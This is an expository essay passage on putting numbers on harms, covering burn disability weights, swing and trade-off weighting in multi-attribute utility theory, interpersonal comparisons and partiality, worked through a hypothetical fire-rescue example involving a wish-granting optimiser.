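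The *person trade-off* asks a question about groups of people, such as "One programme saves 100 people from dying in fires. How many people would another have to save from these scars to do as much good?" An answer of 741 gives a weight of 100/741, or 0.135. The GBD study's programme question is a modified version. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) note in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* that critics doubt the validity and reliability of person trade-offs, and that the task is too complex for many members of the public.

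The person trade-off also mixes two questions that the wisher wants to answer separately, first how bad the scars are for one person and then how to weigh harms to different people. Someone who thinks no number of scars could outweigh a death cannot give any number, even if they consider the scars terrible.

If these methods all measured the same thing, they would give similar weights. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, compared four methods using the GBD study's descriptions of burns. The first used only comparisons of pairs, with "full health" and "being dead" among the conditions. The second combined pairs with the programme question. In the third, people rated conditions from 0 to 100, and in the fourth, they took standard gambles.

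| State of health, long term | GBD 2010 | Pairs only | Pairs and programmes | Rating | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problems on the EQ-5D | – | 0.116 | 0.238 | 0.162 | 0.096 |
| Small burn | 0.018 | 0.236 | 0.279 | 0.387 | 0.191 |
| Large burn, treated | 0.127 | 0.555 | 0.338 | 0.489 | 0.433 |
| Large burn, untreated | 0.438 | 0.745 | 0.372 | 0.577 | 0.448 |

All the methods put the burns in the same order, but they differ in how much worse they rate one burn than another. A treated large burn is 7 times as bad as a small one in the GBD study, 2.4 times as bad when Koreans compare pairs, and 1.2 times as bad when researchers add the programme question. The Korean figures seem too high at the bottom of the scale, because a person with no problems in any of the five areas (first row) should have a weight close to 0 but gets between 0.10 and 0.24. In the standard gamble,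 the odds moved in steps of five percentage points, which is too coarse for a minor scar. Ock and colleagues preferred the weights from pairs alone because those weights separated mild from severe conditions best.

### Injuries as fractions of a life

The US Department of Transportation uses a simpler scale when it decides whether safety measures are worth their cost. It starts from the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

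The department then values each injury as a fraction of this amount. Its 2021 guidance sets the fraction at 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.047 for a moderate one, 0.105 for a serious one, 0.266 for a severe one and 0.593 for a critical one. If a life is valued at $10 million, preventing a serious injury is worth $1.05 million.

These fractions look like disability weights, but each covers the whole injury rather than one year of it, so multiplying them by the years a person has left would be a mistake. The fraction for a serious injury is the same whether the victim is 30 or 75.

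### How reliable are the weights?

A condition's weight can change a great deal when its description changes. Complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033 in the 2010 round of the GBD study and 0.215 in the 2013 round. Critics had objected to some of the original descriptions. Nomura and colleagues explain that the European researchers added the social isolation that comes with more severe hearing loss, and that the GBD study then used their results. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after a revision added incontinence to the description. A description of a burn that mentions itching but not the reactions of strangers could leave out just as much, so the wisher needs to check it against her list of attributes.

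The question "who is healthier?" is also a problem because people don't always think of a disability as poor health. In the European survey, profound intellectual disability had a weight of 0.213, lower than the 0.298 for a bout of acute back pain. Haagsma and colleagues suggest that the short descriptions and the wording of the question may both have contributed to this result. The GBD researchers want to measure loss of health, not loss of welfare, but the wisher presumably cares about more than health. If a burned hand forces a carpenter to give up his trade, his life may go much worse than that of an office worker with the same injury.

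Won and colleagues conclude, from evidence they admit is limited, that burn patients see a burn as bad mainly because of what it does to the rest of their lives. They searched six databases and found 764 articles, but in none of them had researchers asked burn patients for disability weights. Four studies did record how patients describe life after a burn. The patients talked about losing work, feeling ashamed of how they looked and avoiding other people.

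Patients are rarely asked about other conditions either. Won and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which only 4 of 46 studies of disability weights included patients, while 59% used panels of health experts. The usual argument for asking the public is that the weights guide public spending, so they should reflect public opinion. That argument is reasonable for a health budget but weak in the rescue case, where the wisher wants to know what a scar is like to live with. However, people often get used to an injury and then rate it as less bad than they once expected, and it isn't obvious which judgement should count.

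National surveys also disagree with international ones. Nomura and colleagues surveyed 37,318 people in Japan and could compare 226 of their weights with those of the GBD study. In 55 cases, one weight was more than twice the other. Losing a toe had a weight of 0.080 in Japan and 0.006 in the GBD study. Some of the Japanese results are hard to believe, such as a higher weight for a moderate infection (0.424) than for a severe one (0.242). Haagsma and Charalampous surveyed 3,994 people in the Netherlands in 2023. For 76 of 140 conditions, the Dutch weight fell outside the uncertainty range of the European weight, although the Netherlands was one of the four countries in the European survey.

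The weights for long-term burns are more consistent. For a small burn, the weight is 0.018 in Japan, 0.019 in the European survey, 0.024 in the Netherlands and 0.016 in the GBD study. For a treated large burn, the weights are 0.126, 0.161, 0.147 and 0.135, in the same order. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because all three surveys used GBD results to convert their answers to the scale from 0 to 1.

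Errors in the smallest weights can have large effects. In a later study, Spronk and colleagues estimate that burns caused a loss of 9,278 DALYs in the Netherlands in 2018. Burns treated only by a family doctor caused 64% of this loss, at about 0.06 of a healthy year per patient, while the 78 deaths caused 20%. If the weights for the burns treated only by a family doctor are twice what they should be, about a third of the estimated total is excess.

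Some methods avoid the problem by only ranking harms by severity. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing harms from AI systems, uses ranked levels of severity and does not need exact numbers. Rankings do seem to be more stable than exact numbers. On a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical, the Japanese and GBD rankings score 0.88, and the Dutch and European rankings 0.94. But a ranking alone is not enough for the Outcome Pump to decide how much likelihood to give up for a smaller burn, or to compare a long-lasting minor injury with a short serious one.

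### Scoring the six outcomes

The rescue case uses the 2019 GBD weights, mainly because they cover both burns and death. The blister described earlier heals completely in two weeks, so it would take the short-term weight, for a loss of 0.141 × 2/52, or about 0.005 of a healthy year, whichever person had it. From here on, the small burn instead leaves a scar that itches for life. The large burn covers more than 20% of the body and is treated, whoever has it.

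Each injury's score is its long-term weight multiplied by the years the person has left. These scores measure losses, so lower is better.

| Outcome | Calculation | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|
| A: nobody hurt | – | 0 |
| B: mother, small burn | 0.016 × 12 | 0.19 |
| C: bystander, small burn | 0.016 × 50 | 0.80 |
| D: mother, large burn | 0.135 × 12 | 1.62 |
| E: bystander, large burn | 0.135 × 50 | 6.75 |
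| F: mother dies | 1 × 12 | 12 |

This gives a complete ordering, A, B, C, D, E, F, and the size of every gap. A time trade-off is one way to check the scores against intuition. The score for D means twelve years with the scars are as good for the mother as 10.38 healthy years. The score for E means the bystander would give up 6.75 of his fifty years to be rid of the same scars. If 6.75 years seems far too many or too few, the weight may be wrong for this burn.

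The order of C and D is less certain than it looks in the table. The GBD researchers' uncertainty range for the small burn's weight is 0.008 to 0.032, so C could be from 0.4 to 1.6 healthy years. The range for D is about 1.1 to 2.3. Using a different scale can also change the order. Whether an injury is treated matters even more. If the bystander's large burn went untreated, its weight would be 0.455 and E would mean losing 22.75 healthy years, almost twice as many as the mother's death.

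The calculation also leaves out the worst weeks. If the short-term weight for a large burn applies for the first year, D and E each rise by about 0.18. The calculation uses one constant weight for all later years, although people may adapt to their scars or find them harder to live with as they age. The scores do not include the terror of the fire, the grief of anyone who loves the victim, or the fact that one of the two people is the wisher's mother. A disability weight is not yet a swing weight, which also depends on the range of outcomes being compared.

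The most controversial part is multiplying by the years left, which makes the same scar count about four times as much on the bystander as on the mother. This is fairly easy to defend for a scar, because he has to live with it about four times as long. Most people who had to get a permanent scar would presumably rather get it at 75 than at 30.

It is harder to accept for deaths. The mother would lose 12 healthy years by dying, and the bystander would lose 50. Each would lose all the life they had left, and many people think this makes the two deaths equally bad, or at least that hers is not less than a quarter as bad as his. The method also gives less weight to the deaths of people who are already ill. If the mother had the illness Yudkowsky imagined, with eighteen months to live, she would lose only 1.5 healthy years by dying in the fire, and the bystander's large burn would count as more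 than four times as bad as her death. The GBD study avoids part of this problem by using a standard life expectancy for everyone who dies at a given age, but older people's deaths still count for less.

The wisher could instead give every death the same score, say 50, and keep scoring injuries by the healthy years lost. The mother's death would then count as much as anyone else's, but injuries and deaths would no longer be on the same scale. An injury that left her barely better off than dead for 12 years would score just under 12, while her death would score 50.

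## Set the rate at which one harm trades against another

Counting healthy years ranks all six outcomes, but the wisher may disagree with the ranking. She may think a large burn is worse for her mother than losing 1.62 healthy years, or that death is bad in ways that healthy years don't measure. She may also care about things a health scale leaves out, such as the family dog. To put her own judgements into the score, she has to say how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another. This is the *exchange rate* between the two harms.

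The usual framework for setting exchange rates between harms is multi-attribute utility theory. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) set it out in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, the manuscript of a book published the following year. *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs* (Keeney, 1975) is an early application that builds a utility function for choosing an energy policy. The function's eleven attributes include deaths, health effects, radioactive waste and the amount of electricity generated. The paper also includes a dialogue showing how to ask someone about these trade-offs.

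### The additive form

The simplest version of the theory adds up a separate score for each attribute:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Each u is the outcome's score on one attribute, from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best. Each k is that attribute's weight. The weights sum to 1, so the overall score also runs from 0, for an outcome that is worst on every attribute, to 1, for one that is best on every attribute.

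A weight in this formula is the amount by which the total rises when one attribute moves from its worst level to its best. Decision analysts call this move a swing and the weight a *swing weight*. The weight depends on both how far apart the two levels are and how much the wisher cares about that kind of harm. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" as an example of a badly formed question. It makes sense to ask instead how much someone would pay for a safety feature that saves a certain number of lives. Asking the wisher whether her mother matters more than a stranger has the same fault, because it leaves out what might happen to each of them.

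### Swing weighting, step by step

Morton explains the method with an example about wishes. Someone is about to buy a house that is as bad as it could be in every respect. It costs £220,000, is far from the centre, has no character and measures 500 square feet. A fairy godmother offers to improve it, but she isn't sure how many wishes she can grant, so she asks the buyer to rank them. The buyer asks first for a price of £120,000, then for a central location, then for 700 square feet, and last for character. The buyer then values the other three improvements at 0.85, 0.5 and 0.3 times as much as the price cut.

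The wisher can do the same for the fire.

1. Find the worst and best levels of each attribute among the outcomes at hand. The mother's condition runs from dead to unhurt, and the bystander's from a large burn to unhurt.
2. Imagine that everything is at its worst, so the mother dies and the bystander has a large burn.
3. Ask which attribute the wisher would move to its best level if she could move only one. She chooses her mother's condition, so avoiding her mother's death gets 100 points.
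4. Ask how much every other swing is worth compared with that one. She says that sparing the bystander his large burn is worth 60 points.
5. Score the levels in between. She says that if her mother survives, sparing her a large burn is worth 40 points.
6. Check the answers against each other and revise any that clash.

Dividing 100 and 60 by their total gives the formula's weights, 0.625 for the mother's condition and 0.375 for the bystander's. The 40 points are part of the mother's 100, so they don't need their own weight. To compare outcomes, it is easier to keep the points and count how many each outcome loses compared with A.

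The small burns still need scores. By disability weight, a small burn is about 12% as severe as a large one (0.016/0.135). If the wisher accepts that ratio, the bystander's small burn scores 7.1 points and the mother's 4.7. The last column of the table rescales the healthy years lost so that the mother's death also scores 100.

| Outcome | Points lost | Healthy years lost, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
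| A: nobody hurt | 0 | 0 |
| B: mother, small burn | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| C: bystander, small burn | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| D: mother, large burn | 40 | 13.5 |
| E: bystander, large burn | 60 | 56 |
| F: mother dies | 100 | 100 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the wisher rates her mother's burns about three times as bad. Love for her mother cannot explain this, because the 40 and the 100 are both about her mother. Her answers imply a disability weight of 0.4 for a large burn, so twelve years with the scars would be only as good as 7.2 healthy years. She may believe that, or she may have been picturing the first weeks in hospital. If 7.2 years seems wrong to her, she should lower the 40. Suppose she keeps the 40 after thinking about it.

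*Trade-off weighting* produces the same kind of number, but the person doesn't have to estimate a fraction. The house buyer compares a cheap, small house with an expensive, large one and prefers the cheap one. The price of the cheap house then rises until the buyer has no preference. In Morton's example this happens at £180,000, which removes half the value of the price cut, so size gets half the weight of price. The wisher could decide how many of her mother's twelve years she would give up to spare the bystander his large burn. If the answer is 7.2 and she values every year equally, the burn is worth 60 points.

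### A weight belongs to a range

The UK government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of a family choosing a car. If all the cars are about equally safe, safety should have a low weight even though it is very important to the family, because it hardly distinguishes one car from another.

The same mistake can reverse a choice in the fire. Suppose firefighters hose down the bystander's side of the building, so the worst he can now suffer is a small burn. That burn becomes the bottom of the scale for his condition, which shrinks the swing on this attribute to about 12% of its old size, so its weight should fall from 60 to 7.1. One rescue would end in C and another in D.

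| Weight of the bystander's condition | Points lost in C | Points lost in D | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 (corrected) | 7.1 | 40 | C |
| 60 (old) | 60 | 40 | D |

With the old weight, an optimiser would let the mother suffer a burn over more than a fifth of her body to spare a stranger an itchy scar. A partial correction might not be enough, because if the wisher moves the weight only a third of the way to its proper value, it falls to about 42 and the optimiser still chooses D. If she moves it halfway, it falls to about 34 and the optimiser chooses C.

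Experiments suggest that people often adjust their weights too little for the range of outcomes. Fischer (1995) tested three ways of setting weights in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. Swing weights and trade-off weights did change, but less than the theory requires. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-off weights between 0.63 and 0.78.

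Fischer attributed the differences to how much each method makes people compare attributes. Someone can rate the importance of safety without thinking about anything else, but cannot answer a trade-off question that way. However, trade-off questions led people to give the most important attribute more weight than the other methods did. In the fire, they might lead the wisher to give too much weight to the mother's death. It therefore seems sensible for the wisher to use both swing and trade-off questions, and to think again if the answers differ.

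Other studies found similar or weaker adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found too little adjustment with both methods they tested. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change it when the list of options changes. An experiment that Monat describes fits this explanation. Beattie and Baron found no response to range in five of six experiments, and the exception used made-up scales that people could not relate to anything they knew.

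Monat concludes that people should stop trying to adjust. He recommends *global scales*, whose ends are the best and worst levels a person can reasonably imagine, so the scale doesn't change with the options. In his example, a person chooses between three cars priced from $15,900 to $16,100 and gives price 70% of the weight. If the price scale covers only that $200 range, the cheapest car wins, although the most expensive one is better in every other respect. A full adjustment would cut the weight of price to 18% and reverse the result. With the weights Monat gives for an index of 0.62, the weight of price falls only to 51%, and the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 points to 4.94. He designed the example to show the problem, and he accepts that poor adjustment often makes no difference to a decision.

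A global scale would have prevented the mistake about the hosed-down bystander. If his condition were always measured from dead to unhurt, reducing the danger to a small burn would not change its weight. But the wisher would then have to judge a swing that this fire cannot produce, and a question about the burn itself is closer to the choice she faces. If a large burn to him counts for 60 points and has a disability weight of 0.135, his death must count for 60/0.135, or about 444 points, which makes it more than four times as bad as her mother's death. Many people would reject that, and would then have to change the 60, the disability weight or the assumption that points rise in proportion to severity. Monat also doubts that swing weights belong on a global scale, because this seems to correct for range twice. It wouldn't if the swing covers the whole scale.

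Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) lists 12 mistakes that make exchange rates less useful. For someone ranking burns, the most dangerous is probably setting a rate without saying how large a burn it applies to.

### When adding works

Adding up scores assumes that the exchange rate between any two attributes stays the same whatever the levels of the others. Decision analysts call this *mutual preferential independence*. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain that with three or more attributes, an additive function can represent a person's ranking of certain outcomes if and only if this condition holds. (With two attributes there is no third one to vary, so the theory needs a different condition.)

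*An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024) warns that the condition may fail when someone cannot compare two swings and answers "it depends". If the wisher had treated "mother dies" and "mother has a large burn" as separate attributes, she would have had to say how much avoiding the burn matters. Her answer would have depended on whether her mother survives, because permanent scars are no burden to someone who has died. Combining the two into a single attribute, her mother's condition, removes the problem.

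Morton has a similar example in which a house buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but doesn't much care about having both. The buyer really wants somewhere to exercise, so one attribute for that can replace the other two. Combining attributes is usually simpler than complicating the formula.

Severity and duration are harder to separate. Morton points out that adding points for each would give a health improvement some value even if it lasted no time. Scores in healthy years avoid this by multiplying severity by duration.

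Smith and Dyer show how easily an analyst can miss this. They imagine a person who values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is the quality of life from 0 to 1, l is its length in years, and u(c) depends on how much the person can spend. When the analyst asks what quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person says 0.6. If the analyst asks similar questions about length and spending and then adds up the scores, the result can rank lives wrongly. For example, with equal weights on quality and on √(l/50), and the same spending, one year in perfect health scores higher than twenty years at a quality of 0.4, even though the twenty years are worth nearly twice as much by the person's own formula.

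To place the halfway point correctly, the analyst has to ask about exchanges. Starting from a life of 50 years in each case, at what quality would the person give up as many years to rise from 0.2 to that quality as to rise from there to 1? The answer is about 0.447, and the person would give up about 27.6 years for each improvement. An additive formula ranks these lives correctly only if it adds the logarithms of quality, length and u(c). The person who answered 0.6 correctly identified the halfway point in how good life feels, but an additive formula needs 0.447.

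### Both burned or neither

So far the outcomes have been certain, but the Outcome Pump and human rescuers both work with probabilities, so the points also have to guide choices between risks. The wisher can check whether they do with a standard gamble. If her points are utilities, she should be indifferent between D for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of F. If she would not accept a 40% risk of her mother's death to avoid the scars, she needs different numbers for choices between risks.

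Gambles also avoid the objection that questions of the form "how much better?" have no clear meaning. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who said he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant." A person could at least choose between a certain burn and a risk of death.

Adding requires a stronger kind of independence once risk comes in. The following two gambles test for it:

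- the *shared gamble*: an even chance that both the mother and the bystander get large burns or that neither does;
- the *one-victim gamble*: an even chance that only the mother gets a large burn or that only the bystander does.

The mother has a 50% chance of a large burn in both gambles, and so does the bystander. Additive scores depend only on these separate chances, so both gambles score the same. If the wisher prefers one gamble, she cares about which burns happen together and should not add up the scores. A fuller test repeats the question with other levels of injury.

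A multiplicative form can represent such a preference:

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Here each k is the utility of an outcome in which that attribute is at its best and all the others are at their worst. The weights no longer have to sum to 1, and K measures how the attributes interact. If K is 0, they don't interact and the additive form applies. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) gives conditions under which a utility function must be either multiplicative or additive. Each condition involves only trade-offs between two attributes or gambles on one attribute, so people can check them by answering fairly simple questions. For the mother and the bystander, the main requirement is that the wisher's attitude to gambles about one person's burns doesn't depend on what happens to the other.

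With two attributes it is easy to find K. When both are at their best, U and both u's equal 1, so 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂). This gives

K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂)

Leaving aside the wisher's earlier points for now, suppose she cares equally about the two burns. An outcome scores 0 if both people are burned, 1 if neither is, and k if only one is.

| k for each person | K | Expected utility, shared gamble | Expected utility, one-victim gamble | Preferred gamble |
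|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | shared |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no preference |
| 0.6 | −0.56 | 0.5 | 0.6 | one-victim |

With k = 0.4, a burn to one person lowers utility from 1 to 0.4, and a burn to the other as well removes only the remaining 0.4. The wisher regards most of the damage as done once anybody gets burned, so she values the chance that nobody will be. She might also dislike one person being burned while the other is unharmed.

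With k = 0.6, one burn counts as a loss of 0.4, and a second burn adds 0.6. The wisher mainly wants to avoid both people getting burned, perhaps because an unhurt person could call for help and look after the other. To guarantee that one person escapes, she accepts that the other will certainly be burned. Neither attitude seems irrational. Some people will object that each person faces exactly the same risk in the shared gamble as in the one-victim gamble, so neither has a reason to prefer one. Anyone who finds that objection decisive should add the two people's harms together.

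If the wisher adds her earlier points for the two large burns, the total is 40 + 60 = 100, the same as for her mother's death. Suppose she finds this too high and settles on 80 for both burns together. The expected loss is then 40 points in the shared gamble and 50 in the one-victim gamble, so she prefers the shared gamble. On a scale where two large burns score 0 and no burns score 1, the weights are 0.25 for sparing the mother and 0.5 for sparing the bystander, and K is 2.

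### When no single rate seems right

The wisher may be unable to say whether the bystander's large burn is worth 60 points, 50 or 70. Analysts usually try several weights and see whether the result changes. In an example in the UK government's guidance, raising one weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others by five points each moves an option from second place to first. (The switch depends on a score that is 40 in one of the guidance's tables and 80 in the next.)

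She can also use a range in the ranking itself. Suppose she keeps her mother's large burn at 40 points and her mother's death at 100, but will only say that the bystander's large burn is worth between 30 and 80. His small burn is then worth between 3.6 and 9.5. The table shows the six pairs of outcomes that were hard to rank at the start.

| Pair | Points lost | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B or C | 4.7 or 3.6–9.5 | undecided |
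| B or E | 4.7 or 30–80 | B |
| C or D | 3.6–9.5 or 40 | C |
| C or F | 3.6–9.5 or 100 | C |
| D or E | 40 or 30–80 | undecided |
| E or F | 30–80 or 100 | E |

Even this wide range of weights settles four of the six pairs, because in each, the same outcome is better at every weight in the range. The other two depend on whether the bystander's large burn counts for more or less than 40 points, that is, on whether the same burn is worse on him or on her mother.

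Suppose she thinks hard about D and E and still cannot rank them. The *small-improvement argument* suggests that they are not equally bad. Let D+ be the same as D except that her mother leaves hospital a week earlier, which makes D+ better than D. If D and E were equally bad, D+ would also be better than E. But even with the shorter hospital stay, she still cannot say whether D+ is better than E. So D and E are not equally bad, and if neither is worse than the other, her ordering is incomplete.

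The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both defended arguments of this kind. Raz concludes that such options are incomparable, while Chang concludes that they are comparable but "on a par", a relation different from better, worse and equally good.

One reply is that the wisher doesn't know which outcome is worse. Someone looking at two large jars of coins may be unable to tell which holds more, even after adding a coin to one of them, though one may well hold more. Her hesitation over D+ could be like that, in which case it doesn't show that her ordering has a gap. Another reply, which John Broome has defended, is that "worse than" is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, and perhaps no exact number of points separates burns that are worse than D from burns that aren't.

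The reply from ignorance is convincing against anyone who treats hesitation as proof of incomparability. It is less convincing about preferences than about coins, because nobody can count the wisher's preferences to find the answer. In practice she can try to find out more. If talking to burn patients narrows her range from 30–80 to 50–65, she was at least partly ignorant, and E is now worse than D throughout the range. If nothing narrows it, choosing the midpoint is a decision rather than a discovery. (A wisher who refuses to name a rate because she thinks no number of burns could outweigh a death is not undecided. She is giving death *lexical priority*, so that lesser harms only break ties.)

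A single utility function cannot leave the question open. Morton explains that a function can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete and free of cycles, so assigning one number to each outcome always ranks D against E or ties them. An objective can instead keep the whole range of weights and reject an outcome only if another available outcome is better under every weight. But if the optimiser can change course and moves freely between outcomes it cannot rank, it might go from D+ to E and then from E to D, and the mother would spend an extra week in hospital for nothing. A rule against accepting any outcome worse than one it has already given up would prevent this.

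The Outcome Pump has no such option, because it needs a definite chance of a reset for every outcome. If the wisher gives D and E the same chance of a reset, their relative likelihood depends on the odds in the fire itself.

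## Decide whether it matters who is burned

The wisher could not rank D, in which her mother has the large burn, against E, in which the bystander has it. She may be unsure how much the same burn would harm each person. She may also be unsure whether to give more weight to harm to her mother than to harm to a stranger. The scores in healthy years are based on the assumption that a year with scars is equally bad for both people, and they include no extra weight for her mother.

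### Can anyone compare two people's burns?

Because nobody can feel another person's pain, many economists and philosophers, including Lionel Robbins in an influential 1932 book, have concluded that nobody can meaningfully compare how much two people suffer. The economist John Harsanyi spent much of his career arguing against them. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) separates comparisons of levels (who is better off) from comparisons of differences (who gains or loses more). Adding up harms requires comparing differences. The mother may be worse off than the bystander, with or without a burn, because she has arthritis and few friends left, but the wisher needs to know how much worse off being burned would make each of them.

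According to Harsanyi, the same laws determine how every person's utility depends on their situation and on the psychological traits that explain their tastes. Nobody knows these laws well, so people often misjudge others, especially those from very different backgrounds, but their estimates are still meaningful. He admits that some comparisons may be impossible, such as judging how much admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art enjoy it. But he thinks sceptics exaggerate the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and calamities, which presumably include burns.

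Harsanyi suggested making such a comparison by imagining oneself in each person's place, with that person's tastes. The wisher would ask whether she would rather be her mother with a scarred arm or the bystander with a scarred arm. Philosophers call the answer an *extended preference*. If she can also rank gambles between these lives, her answers show how large the differences between them are, as well as their order.

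Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, finds two faults in this method. Some facts about a person are essential to who they are, so the wisher cannot fully put herself in the place of a man with different parents. She might also prefer his life for moral reasons unrelated to how well it goes for him. Adler replaces empathy with sympathy, so she would ask what she wants for each person out of concern for them. He also allows sympathetic people to disagree, whereas Harsanyi assumed that everyone's extended preferences would ultimately match.

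Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, accept that someone can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, but doubt that such preferences can support comparisons of well-being. Depending on the details, a theory that bases comparisons on them overrides people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a great many comparisons unsettled, or has other odd commitments. Yet they regard some comparisons as obviously true, such as that someone who gives $5 towards a mosquito net loses far less than the child who gets the net can expect to gain. Their argument is a problem for people who think well-being consists only of satisfied preferences, but someone who thinks pain is bad in itself can still compare burns partly by how much they hurt.

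The comparisons don't have to be exact. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) adapts a story of Harsanyi's about a spare concert ticket. Isolde is a pianist who has complained for months about missing the concert. Jack doesn't like classical music but would rather go than stay at home. If they are otherwise about equally well off, Isolde should get the ticket, and we can tell this without a unit for measuring happiness.

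For choices involving risk, Pivato sets upper and lower limits on the rate for converting one person's utility into another's, then ranks prospects much as the wisher did with her range of points. He proves that anyone who accepts the rough comparisons must accept at least the rankings this method gives, provided that their own ranking treats people alike, favors what is better for everyone, and follows a standard rule for combining risks.

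Suppose a year with a given injury, or a year lost to death, may be anywhere from half as bad to twice as bad for the mother as for the bystander. Her loss is then between 0.81 and 3.24 of his healthy years in D, and between 6 and 24 in F. His losses are still 0.80 in C and 6.75 in E. The wisher could not rank any of the six hard pairs without a comparison between people. She can now rank all of them except E and F using this very rough one, although C beats D only narrowly.

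She could find reasonable limits by asking several people and keeping only the comparisons they all agree on. Pivato warns against using majority vote, because majorities could rank A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Even if people can compare losses, it isn't obvious that they should add them up. Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The version in Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, has three conditions:

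- for each person, the ranking of risky prospects from better to worse for that person follows expected utility theory;
- the overall ranking follows expected utility theory too;
- a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall (the Pareto condition).

If all three hold, a weighted sum represents the overall ranking:

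U = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

Each u is one person's utility and each c is a positive weight. The argument is roughly as follows. If two prospects give everybody the same expected utility, the Pareto condition makes them tie, so the overall score can depend only on people's expected utilities. An even chance of two prospects gives each person the average of their utilities from the two, and its overall score must also be the average of the two overall scores. A function that preserves averages has to be a weighted sum, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto condition still leave something close to a weighted sum.

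The wisher has already violated the Pareto condition by preferring the shared gamble (both burned or neither) to the one-victim gamble, since the condition requires her to rank them equally. Greaves notes that someone who thinks equality is good in itself has a reason to side with her. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the condition that the overall ranking follow expected utility theory. If D and E are equally bad, the theory implies that tossing a coin between them is just as bad as choosing either, but many people think the toss is fairer.

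Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't say what the weights should be. A person's utility scale has no natural unit, so multiplying the mother's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten changes nothing. As *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) explains, the weights can even disappear into the utility functions, which leaves what looks like a plain sum. But a plain sum doesn't treat people equally unless one unit means the same amount of well-being for each of them. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi showed at most that overall good is a *weighted* sum of well-being. (She defends him against another objection, due to Amartya Sen and John Weymark, that utilities based on gambles may not measure well-being. She thinks that dispute is mostly about the meaning of the word.)

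A child can satisfy all three conditions whether she counts everyone's losses equally or counts her mother's five times as much as anyone else's. Equal weights need a further assumption. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds the condition that the ranking stays the same when people swap places. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also proves the weighted sum first and needs another step to make the weights equal.

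### The case for treating them alike

An impartial ranking does not change when two people swap places, provided they swap everything that affects how well their lives go. If the mother and the bystander swap only their scars, the damage is different, because she would live with scars for 12 years and he would for 50. An impartial wisher can therefore rank E below D because the bystander has more years left, but she cannot rank E above D on the grounds that the victim in D is her mother.

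*Narrowly person-affecting axiology* (Adler, 2024) defends this kind of impartiality by giving each person a claim in favour of whichever outcome is better for them, with a strength that depends on how much better it is. Scored in healthy years, the bystander's claim against E is worth 6.75 and the mother's claim against D is worth 1.62. Being the wisher's mother does not strengthen her claim. Adler argues that the same reasoning plausibly supports a more equal distribution of well-being over whole lifetimes. Uninjured, the mother would live to 87 and the bystander to 80, so if years lived are a rough guide to lifetime well-being, this slightly strengthens the case for sparing him.

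In Harsanyi's second argument for impartiality, people choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone involved. Someone with a 50% chance of being the mother and a 50% chance of being the bystander expects to lose 0.81 healthy years in D and 3.4 in E, so they would choose D.

### The case for favouring a parent

Few people are this impartial. Lange's (2022) survey of the philosophy of partiality begins from the ordinary belief that we owe more to our children, spouses and friends than to strangers. Many philosophers think that such relationships create special obligations, much as promises do. The wisher's mother raised her, so the wisher may owe her mother protection that she doesn't owe the bystander.

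In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams discusses a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. Williams says the man has "one thought too many" if he first works out that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations. Williams believed that close attachments and personal projects give people their reasons to go on living. He thought morality could not reasonably demand that people give these up whenever doing so would produce more good overall, counting everyone equally.

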